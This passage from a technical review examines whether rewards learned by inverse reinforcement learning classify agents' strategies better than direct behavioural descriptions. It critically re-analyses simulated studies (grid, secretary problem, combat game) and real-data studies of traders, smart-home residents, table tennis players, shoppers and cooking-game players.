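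Projection IRL also returns rewards, yet its score is within 0.01 of the score for feature expectations at every number of runs. Qiao and Beling attribute this to the short runs, which show too little about an agent's long-term goal. Another possible reason is how the method calculates its reward weights, which are the agent's feature expectation minus a blend of the feature expectations of learned policies. All the agents here faced the same environment, so the blend may have been much the same for each. Subtracting the same blend from every agent's vector leaves the distances between agents unchanged, so k-means would then find the same clusters as it does with feature expectations.

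Something other than producing rewards must therefore explain why the Gaussian-process method succeeds. One difference is that it uses the agent's choices. For each square, it ranks the actions the agent took above the others, and it applies this evidence to nearby squares too. This gives a value for each of five actions on each of 100 squares. The feature expectation uses only the squares the agent visited. The feature trajectory includes actions, but it averages their code numbers, which obscures which actions the agent took.

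A fairer comparison would use the share of each action on each square, smoothed over neighbouring squares in the same way. Qiao and Beling did not test this, though there would have been enough data. From a corner, for example, an agent makes its six choices on at most 21 squares, so 16 runs give 96 choices, or an average of at least 4.5 per square. Their result shows that a smoothed record of choices beats an unsmoothed record of places, but not whether turning the choices into a reward helped.

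It is also somewhat unclear what the classes were. In the preprint, the labels are themselves rewards, which favours IRL. The conference version, *Recognition of Agents Based on Observation of Their Sequential Behavior* (Qiao and Beling, 2013), contains an identical table of scores, but its agents each follow one of two policies with noise added. For example, one group might prefer routes near the border for the scenery, while the other cuts through the centre to avoid traffic.

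If the conference version is right, the labels did not favour IRL, and the success of the Gaussian-process method is more impressive. The two groups could even share a destination and differ only in their route, which a reward for every action on every square can capture but a reward on the destination alone cannot. The natural way to describe the behaviour would then be to estimate the policy, which is again the smoothed table of action shares that nobody tested.

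### Hiring by rules that the model cannot express

The secretary problem is a harder test for IRL because two of the three hiring rules do not correspond to any policy in the assumed MDP. Qiao and Beling first tested whether each representation could identify which of the three rules an agent was using. Both were 100% accurate in tenfold cross-validation. If "strategy" means the kind of rule an agent follows, the two representations performed equally well, but the task was too easy to reveal a difference between them.

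Differences between the two methods appeared when all the agents used the same rule. For each rule, Qiao and Beling simulated 300 agents, 100 at each of three values of the rule's parameter, and added some noise to each agent's value. They then used k-means to try to recover the three groups, either from feature expectations, which describe behaviour, or from rewards learned by Bayesian IRL. The records covered 1 to 91 hiring problems per agent. The table gives the NMI scores.

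| Rule | 1 run, behaviour | 1 run, reward | 11 runs, behaviour | 11 runs, reward | 91 runs, behaviour | 91 runs, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.056 | 0.550 | 0.385 | 0.689 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Successive non-candidate | 0.055 | 0.133 | 0.292 | 0.719 | 0.649 | 0.986 |
| Candidate-counting | 0.023 | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.497 | 0.688 | 0.654 |

Qiao and Beling report results at ten record lengths for each of three rules, and rewards scored higher than behaviour in 28 of the 30 comparisons. For the cutoff rule, rewards learned from 11 runs did about as well as behaviour from 21 to 31 runs. For candidate counting, it took between 41 and 51 runs of behaviour to match rewards from 11 runs. For the successive non-candidate rule, even 91 runs of behaviour did not match them.

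#### Why a wrong model can still help

In the assumed MDP, the state is only the current candidate's position. If the current candidate is applicant i, the next is applicant j with probability i/(j(j − 1)). For example, the next candidate after applicant 2 is applicant 4 with probability 1/6, because applicant 3 has a 2/3 chance of not being the best so far and applicant 4 then has a 1/4 chance of being the best so far.

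The candidate-counting rule depends only on how many candidates have gone by. The state leaves out this count, but position gives some information about it. An agent with ℓ = 2 hires the third candidate it meets. If it is still searching when a candidate turns up in tenth place, that candidate is the third so far with probability 73% and otherwise the second. An observer who sees only positions would therefore see the agent hire there 73% of the time. An agent with ℓ = 3 that is still searching hires there only 44% of the time. An IRL method can fit these rates by assigning the two agents different rewards, even though neither has a reward in this MDP.

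This supports Qiao and Beling's argument that IRL can help classify agents that are not maximising anything in the model. But it doesn't show that IRL is the best way to detect the difference, because the hiring rates by position would also reveal it.

Feature expectations may have been at a disadvantage because of how they represent position. If they have one entry per position, then in single runs that differ only in who was hired, an agent that hired applicant 40 looks as different from one that hired applicant 41 as from one that hired applicant 90. A reward estimate that carries evidence from one position to the next would place the first two close together. This could explain much of the gap for the cutoff rule, where a single run already confines h to the range between the last candidate rejected and the one hired. An analyst could represent the same information without IRL by recording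 the hired applicant's position as a number.

#### The reversal for candidate counting

For candidate counting, the reward score levelled off near 0.65 at about 41 runs. The behavioural score kept rising and moved ahead at 81 runs (0.671 against 0.656). Its final lead, 0.688 against 0.654, is small, and Qiao and Beling give no measure of uncertainty for it. The shape of the two curves is better evidence than the crossover, and is what we would expect from the data-processing inequality if the reward leaves out something about the strategy that the behavioural description keeps.

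With one entry per position, the entries of a feature expectation from a single run add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, with one term for each candidate the agent met. At γ = 0.95, the total is 2.85 for an agent that hires the third candidate and 3.71 for one that hires the fourth. One run is therefore enough to identify ℓ from the total, unless the pool runs out first. K-means does not single out the total, so it needs many runs before the difference stands out from the chance variation in where the candidates fell.

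An analyst who suspected a counting rule could count the candidates that each agent passed over, and would probably beat both methods in the table. IRL doesn't require guessing the rule, which is an advantage when the observer doesn't know how the agents decide. The secretary problem is good evidence that rewards organise scarce data better than feature expectations do, even under a wrong model, but it is much weaker evidence against behavioural descriptions designed for the task.

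### Thirty-six battles

In the combat game, Rucker and colleagues used "strategy" in a sense closer to its ordinary meaning. A blue squad of 11 soldiers met a red squad of 12 in a flat, open area of 340 by 340 metres. The game's software controlled each soldier, and the experimenters nudged each squad towards a general plan. Red always assaulted, while blue assaulted, flanked or fell back. The simulator recorded each soldier's position and health every three seconds.

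| Blue's order | Matches | Average length (range) | Average red deaths | Average blue deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 12 | 192 s (57–402) | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Flank | 13 | 162 s (54–279) | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| Fall back | 11 | 202 s (54–468) | 7.6 | 7.1 |

These summary statistics would not identify the order very well, since the ranges overlap almost completely. Rucker and colleagues instead described a soldier's situation at each moment by six features. Four of them are the distances to the nearest and farthest living members of each side, and the other two are the smallest and largest values of a measure of the angles between the sides. After scaling every feature to lie between 0 and 1, they compared situations with a Gaussian kernel, which has the general form

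k(s, s′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / 2σ² )

where x and x′ are the two lists of features and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two identical situations have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The squad's kernel expectation μ(squad) averages over all its recorded situations. It works like a profile, because it gives the average similarity of any new situation to those in which the squad spent its time. This profile, multiplied by a constant, is the behavioural representation.

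#### From profile to reward

The IRL algorithm is a kernel version of Abbeel and Ng's projection method. It controls one blue soldier in a recorded match and goes through these steps:

1. Pick a random reward, learn a policy for it, and compute the profile of the soldier who follows that policy. This is the first blend.
2. Subtract the blend from the squad's profile. The difference is the new reward.
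3. Learn a policy for this reward and compute its profile.
4. Move the blend towards the new profile, stopping where it comes closest to the squad's.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the blend is close enough to the squad's profile.
6. From all the rewards tried, keep the one whose policy has the profile nearest to the squad's.

Step 2 gives every situation s the reward

R(s) = ⟨ μ(squad) − μ(blend), k(s, ·) ⟩

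The angle brackets denote an inner product, which here is the average similarity of s to the squad's situations minus its average similarity to the blend's. Suppose there are only two situations, near the enemy and far from it, and their similarity to each other is 0.1. The squad spends 80% of its time near the enemy and the blend spends 50%. Being near the enemy then has an average similarity of 0.82 to the squad's situations and 0.55 to the blend's, so its reward is 0.27. The reward for being far away is −0.27. The reward is positive for situations in which the squad spent more time than the learned policies did.

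Rewards from later rounds are harder to interpret as preferences, because by then the blend already resembles the squad and the reward reflects whatever the earlier policies still failed to copy. The learned policies were also imperfect. In tests with random rewards, Rucker and colleagues' learning method did better than several standard algorithms given the same 10,000 interactions with the environment, but it fell short of the true optimum.

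#### What the rewards separated

The two dendrograms differed more clearly than the t-SNE maps did. The one built from behaviour showed little pattern, but in the one built from rewards, one cluster contained 82% of the fallbacks and another contained 80% of the assaults and flanks combined. The remaining cluster held the seven close starts mentioned earlier.

The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the reward clusters.

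| Cluster | Assault | Flank | Fall back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close starts | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mostly retreats | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Mostly attacks | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Outside the close starts, the clusters separate fallbacks from the other two orders without error, but they don't separate assaults from flanks at all. The NMI is 0.48, compared with about 0.05 for random clusters of these sizes, and the best matching of clusters to orders gives 61% accuracy. So the rewards clearly reflected whether the squad was retreating, but a simple measure of whether the soldiers were moving away from the enemy might have made this fairly coarse distinction just as well.

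The method may not have caused the errors in matches with close starts. Soldiers in those matches often died quickly, so the game's software had little time to carry out its orders. A squad ordered to flank may never have flanked, and its label would then describe the order and not the behaviour. Four of the reward classifier's errors came from these seven matches. If we exclude the seven, the classifier was right in at least 23 of the remaining 29 (79%), though excluding cases after seeing where the errors fell favours the classifier.

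Over all 36 matches, the reward classifier got four more right than the behaviour classifier (72% accuracy against 61%), which is at best suggestive. To get below p = 0.05 in an exact paired test, it would have had to classify correctly at least six matches that the behaviour classifier got wrong, with no matches where the reverse happened. The clustering result also gives some support for rewards, but it isn't fully independent because it comes from the same matches and the same run of the IRL algorithm.

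### Did the reward help, or the subtraction?

The formula for the reward suggests that the gain may have little to do with what the squad wanted. Each reward is the squad's profile minus a blend of the profiles of learned policies in the same match, unless the random first reward happened to give the best policy. If the blend had been the same in all 36 matches, subtracting it would have left the distances between matches unchanged. The dendrogram would have been identical, and so would the predictions of an SVM with a linear or Gaussian kernel. Any advantage of the rewards must therefore come from differences in the blend between matches.

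Part of this variation comes from the match itself, which could help. Suppose, for example, that each profile is a single number, the soldier's average closeness to the enemy.

| Match | Squad | Soldier moving at random in the same match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault, near start | 0.90 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Fallback, near start | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Assault, far start | 0.50 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
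| Fallback, far start | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

No threshold on the squad's own number classifies all four matches correctly, because a squad that retreats from a near start is still closer to the enemy than one that attacks from a far start. The difference separates the attack and retreat orders perfectly, but the subtraction only corrects for where the squads began and doesn't infer a preference.

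The grid results fit this explanation. Every agent in the grid started on the same square and faced the same transition probabilities, so there were no differences in circumstances to correct for, and projection IRL did no better than feature expectations. In the combat game, circumstances varied and a version of the same method did better. This contrast suggests the explanation is right, but the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the length of the recordings.

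However, the seven close starts formed their own cluster, which suggests that the subtraction did not completely remove the effect of starting distance, although the cluster may instead be due to the chaotic fighting. The blend also varied because the learned policies were trained to imitate a different squad each time, which is the only part of the process that can properly be called inferring a reward. The algorithm's random choices added further noise.

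The baseline suggested earlier, the squad's profile minus that of a soldier moving at random in the same match, would help separate these explanations. If the same SVM reached about 72% accuracy with this baseline, the correction for circumstances would explain the gain, and the search for a reward would have added little. If accuracy stayed near 61%, the later rounds of IRL would explain the gain. Thirty-six matches are too few to distinguish these outcomes reliably, but the matches are simulated, so the experimenter could generate several hundred more.

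The correction would still be useful if it turned out to be the whole explanation, because an observer of real agents often has to compare behaviour from different starting points, and projection IRL adjusts for this automatically. But in that case an observer could make the same adjustment without choosing a planner or worrying about which of many equivalent rewards the algorithm returned.

### Simulated traders and later work

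In an earlier study, *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies*, Yang, Paddrik and colleagues (2012) simulated the market for E-Mini S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of large American companies. They modelled each trader's decisions as an MDP and inferred the trader's rewards by linear programming. These rewards were over 90% accurate in distinguishing high-frequency traders, whose programs place and cancel orders very rapidly, from traders with other strategies.

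This is good evidence that a reward can contain enough information to identify a trading strategy. The figure alone doesn't show whether a description of the orders themselves would have done worse. Its significance also depends on the mix of traders, because if nine out of ten belonged to the other group, always guessing that group would be right 90% of the time.

The choice of IRL method seems to matter for traders, as it did on the grid. In the doctoral dissertation *Behavior Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, Yang uses Gaussian-process IRL to handle incomplete records and traders who don't always make the same choice in the same situation. Yang reports that it identifies trading behaviour better than a linear method, and conjectures that rewards are more informative and robust than summary statistics.

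No replication of the grid, secretary or combat experiments appears to have been published. Later simulations have mostly started from rewards and compared ways of using them. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) classify agents by applying a k-nearest-neighbours algorithm to rewards inferred by IRL, and vary the distance used to compare those rewards. Rewards from the same agent were more alike, and rewards from different agents less alike, under their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), than under its competitors.

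The problem that SRRD addresses would also arise in Qiao and Beling's experiments. EPIC, the shaping-proof distance described earlier, averages rewards over many possible moves. Nyanhongo and colleagues point out that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between squares, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square will make fewer than 400 of them. The rewards for the rest may be unknown or meaningless, and they can distort EPIC's averages. SRRD adds further averages to its canonical form so that it depends less on which moves are in the sample. Anyone repeating the grid experiment with six-move runs would therefore have to be careful with EPIC, because it is least reliable on short records, where rewards seemed to help most.

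Another recent simulation concerns agents that differ in how consistently they act. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of two shoppers who want to reach the same electronics store, one who walks straight there and one who keeps turning into side corridors. Most methods that infer several rewards from mixed data assume that all agents act with the same degree of randomness, so they may infer different goals for the two shoppers.

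Zhu and colleagues describe each agent by one of K rewards and one of H temperatures, where a higher temperature means more random choices. They fix the average and overall size of each reward, so the model can't explain a shopper's careless choices as weaker preferences overall. In their simulations, this model classified trajectories more accurately than one with the same number of groups and a single temperature. However, they compared only these two kinds of reward model, not a behavioural representation.

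The warning about randomness applies to the combat game. Fighting in the close-range matches is chaotic, and the projection method has no temperature parameter to account for this, so the randomness affects the learned reward.

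## What has been found with real people and traders?

Outside a simulation, nobody knows for certain which strategy a person is following, so researchers have tested learned rewards on labels they can check, such as which account sent an order, who won a match, or what a participant studied at college. These labels may be related to a person's strategy, but they are not strategies themselves. Most of the studies also have no behavioural description to compare the rewards with.

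| People | What the rewards had to identify | Behavioural rival | Data kept for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures traders | The account, then the type of trader | None for accounts, summary statistics for types | Other periods from the same accounts |
| Table tennis players | Skill, and competitive or cooperative play | None | Whole players |
| Residents of smart homes | Cognitive diagnosis | None | Probably single months |
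| Online shoppers | Gender and college major | None | None reported |
| Players of a cooking game | Cultural group | None | None |

### Accounts and homes

The highest accuracy comes from real orders for E-Mini futures, the market that some of the same researchers had simulated earlier. In *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification* (journal version 2015), Yang, Qiao and colleagues took the ten accounts with the highest trading volume over four weeks. They split each account's activity into 80 two-hour windows, four on each of 20 trading days, and inferred a reward for every window.

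The MDP has five state variables. Four measure the imbalance between buy and sell orders at different depths of the order book (the list of orders waiting to be filled), and the fifth is the trader's own holding. Each variable can be low, neutral or high, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. The trader can place or cancel an order in one of ten price ranges, or trade immediately at the market price.

An SVM then learned to tell the accounts apart two at a time, training on 60 windows and testing on the remaining 20. Averaged over the 45 pairs, it was right 60.4% of the time with rewards from linear IRL and 96.5% with rewards from Gaussian-process IRL, where guessing would score 50%. With linear rewards, eight of the pairs were no better than a coin toss. With Gaussian-process rewards, the worst pair still scored 80%. (The paper's conclusion puts the gain at 6%, which does not match its own tables.)

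This is a large gap, but the two methods differ in what they describe as well as in how they infer it. The linear reward has one number for each state. The Gaussian-process reward has one for every action in every state, about 7,000 in all, so it can directly represent two traders responding differently to the same market. To compute it, Yang and colleagues first tabulate how often the trader took each action in each state. In one state, for example, the two most common actions made up 26% and 23% of a trader's choices. As in the grid experiment, the researchers did not test this table of action frequencies as an alternative to the reward. Hayes, in *Action-based Feature Representation for Reverse Engineering Trading Strategies*, takes up the idea of describing trading strategies by their actions, but the comparison of accounts includes no such description.

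#### What the random splits can show

Each day has two windows in the morning and two in the afternoon, and each pair overlaps by an hour. If the experimenter picks 60 of an account's 80 windows at random for training, the window that overlaps a given test window is in the training set 76% of the time. The training set then includes half of the orders in the test window. At least one other window from the same day is in the training set about 99% of the time.

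The test therefore shows that an account is recognisable within a given month, mostly from other activity on the same day, but not that the classifier would recognise it a month later, or even in a week missing from its training data. Training on the first three weeks and testing on the fourth would have been more informative. The overlap doesn't easily explain why linear IRL did so much worse, since both methods used the same kind of split, although a vector of 7,000 numbers can hold more of the details that overlapping windows share.

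Yang and colleagues report averaging over 100 random splits, but the real number was probably much smaller. Every entry in their tables is, to rounding, a multiple of 1/160, which would be very unlikely if they had averaged over that many splits.

Even a perfect score on this test would not show whether the rewards had captured strategies. The test treats each account as a single class, including when two accounts run the same program or one account changes its program halfway through the month. A description of strategy alone should fail to distinguish accounts that share a strategy.

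Yang and colleagues judged seven of the ten accounts to be high-frequency traders and three to be opportunistic ones, which allows a rough check. If the paper numbers the accounts consistently, the classifier using Gaussian-process rewards was right 97.9% of the time for pairs of different types and 95.7% for pairs of the same type, so its accuracy hardly depended on a difference in type. Two high-frequency traders may have different strategies, but their firms may also have different habits in sizing their holdings, and the test can't distinguish these explanations.

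The same group's other reports do not settle the question. *Algorithmic trading behavior identification using reward learning method* (2014) also compares only the two IRL methods. The figure of over 95% in Yang's dissertation comes from the same line of work, so neither source is an independent replication.

#### A diagnosis or a floor plan?

In *Analyzing Sensor-Based Individual and Population Behavior Patterns via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lin and Cook (2020) used motion sensors in the homes of eight people over 65, four healthy and four in cognitive decline. They divided each floor plan into cells and treated each day as a trajectory in which the resident either stays in a cell or moves to one of its eight neighbours. IRL returned 14 weights for features such as time spent in the bedroom and activity near the toilet. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees,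 predicted the diagnosis from these weights with 84% accuracy in a leave-one-out test.

Lin and Cook probably left out one month-long sample at a time, because leaving out one home at a time would have given an accuracy that was a multiple of one eighth, such as 75% or 87.5%. The forest would then have trained on other months from the same home, so it could have classified months by the home's layout or the resident's habits instead of by signs of decline. The homes supplied 148 months from healthy residents and 60 from residents in decline, so always answering "healthy" would be right 71% of the time.

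Lin and Cook's other results suggest that this is a real danger. They tested each weight for differences and averaged the p-values, so a lower average indicates larger differences. The average was 0.32 both among the four healthy residents and between the healthy group and the group in decline. This comparison is crude because p-values also depend on the amount of data, but the healthy residents seem to have differed from each other about as much as the two groups did.

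Keeping all of a home's months together would remove the problem but leave only eight test cases. Guessing by coin toss would get at least seven of them right 3.5% of the time.

The study also needed a simpler baseline. In one of the decision trees, the main sign of decline was the weight for activity near the toilet, and Lin and Cook mention that some residents in this group also had mobility problems. The sensors measure this activity directly, so a forest trained on those measurements would have shown whether converting them into preferences made any difference.

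### Types of trader

Yang and colleagues did compare rewards with a behavioural description when they sorted traders into types. The description was a rule by Andrei Kirilenko, a co-author of their paper, and his earlier collaborators, which uses an account's trading volume and holdings:

- small traders deal in nine contracts or fewer in a day;
- fundamental buyers and sellers end the day with a net position of more than 15% of their volume;
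- intermediaries keep their holdings steady and end the day close to zero;
- high-frequency traders are the intermediaries with the highest volume;
- opportunistic traders are all the rest.

Applied strictly, the rule classified almost all of the busiest accounts as opportunistic, so Yang and colleagues relaxed the limit on how much holdings may fluctuate. Even then, only 36% of 120 regularly active accounts kept the same label throughout the four weeks. The rule may be faulty, or some traders may have changed what they did from day to day.

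For the rival classification, Yang and colleagues reduced the reward vectors with PCA and clustered all 800 windows from the ten busiest accounts. The rewards from linear IRL and from Gaussian-process IRL each formed one large cluster and one small one. The small cluster contained mostly windows from traders 1 and 2 under linear IRL, and from traders 1, 2 and 5 under Gaussian-process IRL. A few of each trader's windows fell in the other cluster, which Yang and colleagues interpret as high-frequency traders behaving opportunistically for a while, or opportunistic traders behaving like high-frequency ones. They then scored each trader by how often its windows fell in each cluster, and used a cut-off score to separate the two types.

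The accounts' true types were not known, so Yang and colleagues judged by eye which accounts were opportunistic, using plots of each account's daily volume and end-of-day position, and took those judgements as the reference. They repeated the exercise on ten accounts drawn at random from the busier traders, keeping the cut-offs from the first set. The table gives the number of accounts for which each method's result matched their reading of the plots.

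| Accounts | Gaussian-process rewards | Linear rewards | Summary-statistics rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten busiest | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Ten at random | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Yang and colleagues' approach did better than the statistical one by one account in each set, a difference they describe as "far superior". If these two accounts were the only disagreements, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.5. Reusing the cut-offs was good practice, but twenty accounts are too few to distinguish between methods that are all nearly perfect.

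A bigger problem is that the rewards were judged against an expert's reading of volume and end-of-day position. These are summary statistics, so the standard was itself a description of behaviour, interpreted by a person instead of a formula. In the first set, the rule missed trader 2, whose closing positions varied less than those of traders 1 and 5 but followed the same general pattern. A rule that measured the spread of closing positions over the month might have caught it. Each reward cluster was also named after the label that the rule gave to most of its members, although the clusters were supposed to improve on that rule. The comparison shows that rewards can reproduce an expert's reading of two statistics, which is useful for automating that reading, but it gives little reason to think that rewards reveal more than the statistics do.

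### How close to the expert?

Table tennis at least provides an outcome to compare with the rewards. For *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Muelling, Boularias and colleagues used motion capture to record eight people, five novices and three club players. One club player was the opponent for the other seven, who each played three games: one cooperative, one in which they competed while the opponent returned the ball nicely, and one in which both sides tried to win. The rackets did not allow spin. Only one of the seven won the fully competitive game, taking 41 of 75 rallies, and Muelling and colleagues used this player as the expert.

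Researchers studying table tennis learned a single reward by contrasting the expert with the other players, and scored everyone by it, rather than inferring a reward for each player. The reward's features include where the ball bounced, the ball's speed and angle, and how far it landed from the opponent's racket. Without a model of how people play table tennis, the algorithms could not compute new policies to compare with the expert's, so they used the other players' recorded games instead.

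Muelling and colleagues tried three algorithms. The first applies Abbeel and Ng's margin method to each player's average game. The second works stroke by stroke, comparing each of the expert's situations with similar situations in the other players' games and looking up to three strokes ahead. The third is related to maximum-entropy IRL and reweights the recorded rallies. To test a player, they left out all of that player's data and 20 of the expert's rallies, learned the reward from the remaining data, and measured how far the player's average reward fell short of the expert's. They excluded the feature for winning or losing the rally because it would have revealed the answer.

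| Player | Shortfall, game margin | Shortfall, stroke margin | Shortfall, relative entropy | Points in the competitive game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 1 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 13 |
| Naive 2 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 17 |
| Naive 3 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Naive 4 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Naive 5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 17 |
| Skilled 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 20 |
| Expert, playing cooperatively | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | – |

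Players with smaller shortfalls tended to win more points. Across the six who lost, the correlation between shortfall and points won is −0.84, −0.64 and −0.83 for the three algorithms. These figures are very uncertain with so few players, but the test kept whole players out of the training data, while the studies of traders and homes probably did not keep out whole traders or homes.

#### The novice who played like the expert

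Naive 2 is the exception, because all three algorithms placed this player closer to the expert than Skilled 1, who had trained for years and won more points. Muelling and colleagues suggest that Naive 2 may have chosen shots much as the expert did but executed them badly, hitting the net or missing the table. They also suggest that the features may have omitted something that distinguishes Naive 2 from the expert.

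They lean towards the first explanation because Naive 2 was the best of the novices, winning 12 points against the friendly opponent while the others won between 2 and 5. They suggest that Skilled 1 had the opposite problem, with excellent strokes but poor choices once spin was unavailable. If the first explanation is right, the reward measured strategy and ignored skill, as it should. If the second is right, the reward gave an ordinary novice an expert's score. We can't tell which is right from the recordings, because where a ball lands depends on both the player's aim and the quality of the stroke. Asking the players where they were aiming would have helped.

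The ranking also depends on the settings. When the stroke-by-stroke method used a lookahead of two strokes instead of three, Naive 2 scored 0.21 higher than the expert at the end of rallies, and Skilled 1 scored 0.12 higher.

The last row of the table is perhaps the best evidence that the reward reflects strategy. The same person scored about 0.5 lower when trying to keep the rally going than when trying to win, so differences in skill or habits between players can't explain the gap. However, the opponent was also cooperating, so the incoming balls were different, and the comparison covers only one person.

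#### Is this reward a description of behaviour?

There was no behavioural rival, but the stroke-by-stroke method is very close to being one. Let d be the expert's discounted feature totals minus those of the other players in similar situations. The method chooses weights w to

maximise w·d − λ‖w‖²

and the solution is w = d/2λ. The reward weights are therefore just the behavioural differences on another scale. Scoring a player by them amounts to asking how far the player lies along the line from the average novice to the expert, which a simple classifier of average behaviour would also do. The useful step is the matching of similar situations, which makes allowance for the balls that each player had to return.

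The features do make the result easy to interpret. The expert tended to hit the ball diagonally to the opponent's backhand. On the last stroke before the end of a rally, the expert's reward advantage for sideways distance from the opponent's racket rose from 0.05 to 0.26 under the stroke-by-stroke method. Muelling and colleagues infer that the expert planned to draw the opponent into the left corner and then play to the open side. Naive 2 and Skilled 1 also favoured the backhand but did not follow up in this way. A coach could use this strategy, but Muelling and colleagues found it by comparing features at different moments in the rally. With only one expert and one opponent, it may also reflect that opponent's backhand as much as good table tennis.

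### Gender, college major and culture

An observer may also want to know what kind of person is acting. In *Use of Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identity Prediction* (2011), Hayes, Bao and colleagues asked participants to choose gifts on Walmart's website. Each participant had four trials of five minutes, with a budget of $100 and a profile of the person who would receive the gift. The researchers sorted the site's pages into ten types, such as item lists and checkout pages, and assumed that the reward for viewing another page of type a is

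R(s, a) = wₐ · (M − (sₐ + 1))

where sₐ is the number of pages of that type already viewed and M is the most that anyone would want to see. The falling reward stops the model from opening the same type of page for ever. A computer tried combinations of the ten weights in steps of 0.05 and kept those whose best path came closest to the shopper's. Where several fitted equally well, Hayes and colleagues used the one most similar to the others.

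To predict gender, they tabulated how often each value of each weight occurred among men and among women, and added up the logarithms of the ratios. They predicted "man" when this score was above a threshold, and were right 67.6% of the time. Similar scores identified arts and sciences students with 68.6% accuracy, engineers with 77.9% and commerce students with 86.2%. Combining these scores to choose one of the three majors was 66.2% accurate.

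These percentages are hard to judge because Hayes and colleagues give neither the number of participants nor the size of each group. If about 14% of the trials came from commerce students, always answering "not commerce" would match the most impressive figure. The 66.2% for the three-way choice between majors is well above chance if the majors were equally common, but always guessing the same major would do as well if two thirds of the trials came from it. Hayes and colleagues also report a measure that does not depend on group sizes, the chance that a member of a group scores higher than a non-member, which was 0.745 for gender and 0.810 for commerce.

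The more serious problem is that they appear to have used the same trials to build the tables, choose the thresholds (1.05 for engineering and 0.92 for commerce) and measure the accuracy. Suppose there were 200 trials, half of them by men, each weight fell into one of five bins, and no weight was related to gender. The tables would still reflect chance differences between the men and women in those trials. By a rough calculation, using them to score the same trials would give about 67% accuracy and a 0.74 chance of ranking a man above a woman, almost exactly the published results. With 1,000 trials, the figures would fall to about 58% and 0.61. The published accuracy for gender is therefore weak evidence unless the experiment was large.

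Hayes and colleagues mention the obvious behavioural alternative, the share of visits to each type of page, but do not test it. They argue that it loses the order of the visits, and that people choose the next page partly because of the one they are viewing. Their own model also leaves out the current page, since its state contains only the counts, so it can't represent a habit such as returning to the list after every item. They describe the work as exploratory and acknowledge that no theory predicts different shopping strategies for men and women.

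Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, looked for differences in altruism between two cultural groups in the United States. In their online game, two cooks make onion soup in adjoining kitchens, and one has a much shorter walk to the onions. That cook can leave an onion on a bridge for the other, but loses time by doing so. In the first round, 110 participants who identified as Latino and 190 who identified as White played the cook with the shorter walk, while a computer program controlled the other. Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14.

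The difference is statistically clear, but the groups overlap a lot. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White one about 62% of the time. If the groups were the same size, a cut-off on sharing would identify a person's group correctly roughly 58% of the time.

Oliveira and colleagues pooled each group's onion deliveries and trained one neural-network reward per group, rather than trying to classify individuals. With the value of putting onions in one's own pot set to 1, the value of the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The direction of this difference agrees with the groups' behaviour. But a single reward per group doesn't show how much the values vary within the group, so we can't tell how reliable the gap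 is.

Oliveira and colleagues argue for using a reward because it should carry over to new situations. Simulated agents with the Latino group's reward placed a higher relative value on sharing in six rearranged kitchens. They also gave away more in a different game about donating money, after the researchers had replaced "onion" with "resource" by hand. No people played in the new kitchens or the donation game, so these results show what the learned rewards imply but not whether people from the two groups would behave that way. The researchers also did not train an agent to copy the participants' actions, which would have been the natural comparison.

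The groups also differed in other ways. Men made up 48% of the Latino group but only 22% of the White group, and Oliveira and colleagues name gender and political leaning as other influences on how people played. A reward learned from a whole group includes all of these influences, so gender could explain part of the gap.

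## Can strategies be found without labels?

An observer often has only unlabelled trajectories and must work out how many groups there are and which trajectories belong to each. A clustering algorithm returns groups whatever the data, so the observer also needs a reason to call them strategies. The case for doing so is stronger if the grouping predicts behaviour that the algorithm has not seen, and stronger still if an experimenter can change a group by intervening or if the grouping agrees with independent evidence such as a brain recording.

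### Clustering rewards or clustering trajectories

Qiao and Beling inferred a reward for each agent separately and then clustered the rewards, as Rucker and colleagues did for the dendrograms of the combat game. Each agent's record must therefore be long enough to give a usable reward by itself. On the grid, the clusters were almost useless with eight runs per agent, even though the 400 agents supplied 3,200 runs in total.

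The alternative is to learn the clusters and their rewards together, with one reward per cluster, so that agents with short records can share evidence. Babes-Vroman and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2011. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model in which something is hidden, in this case the cluster that each trajectory came from. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, set out a version that builds on maximum-entropy IRL. The assignment step computes the probability that trajectory i came from cluster j:

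βᵢⱼ = Ψⱼ ∏ₜ πⱼ(aₜ|sₜ) / Σₖ Ψₖ ∏ₜ πₖ(aₜ|sₜ)

Here Ψⱼ is the share of trajectories in cluster j, and πⱼ is the policy that follows from the cluster's reward. The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same for every cluster.

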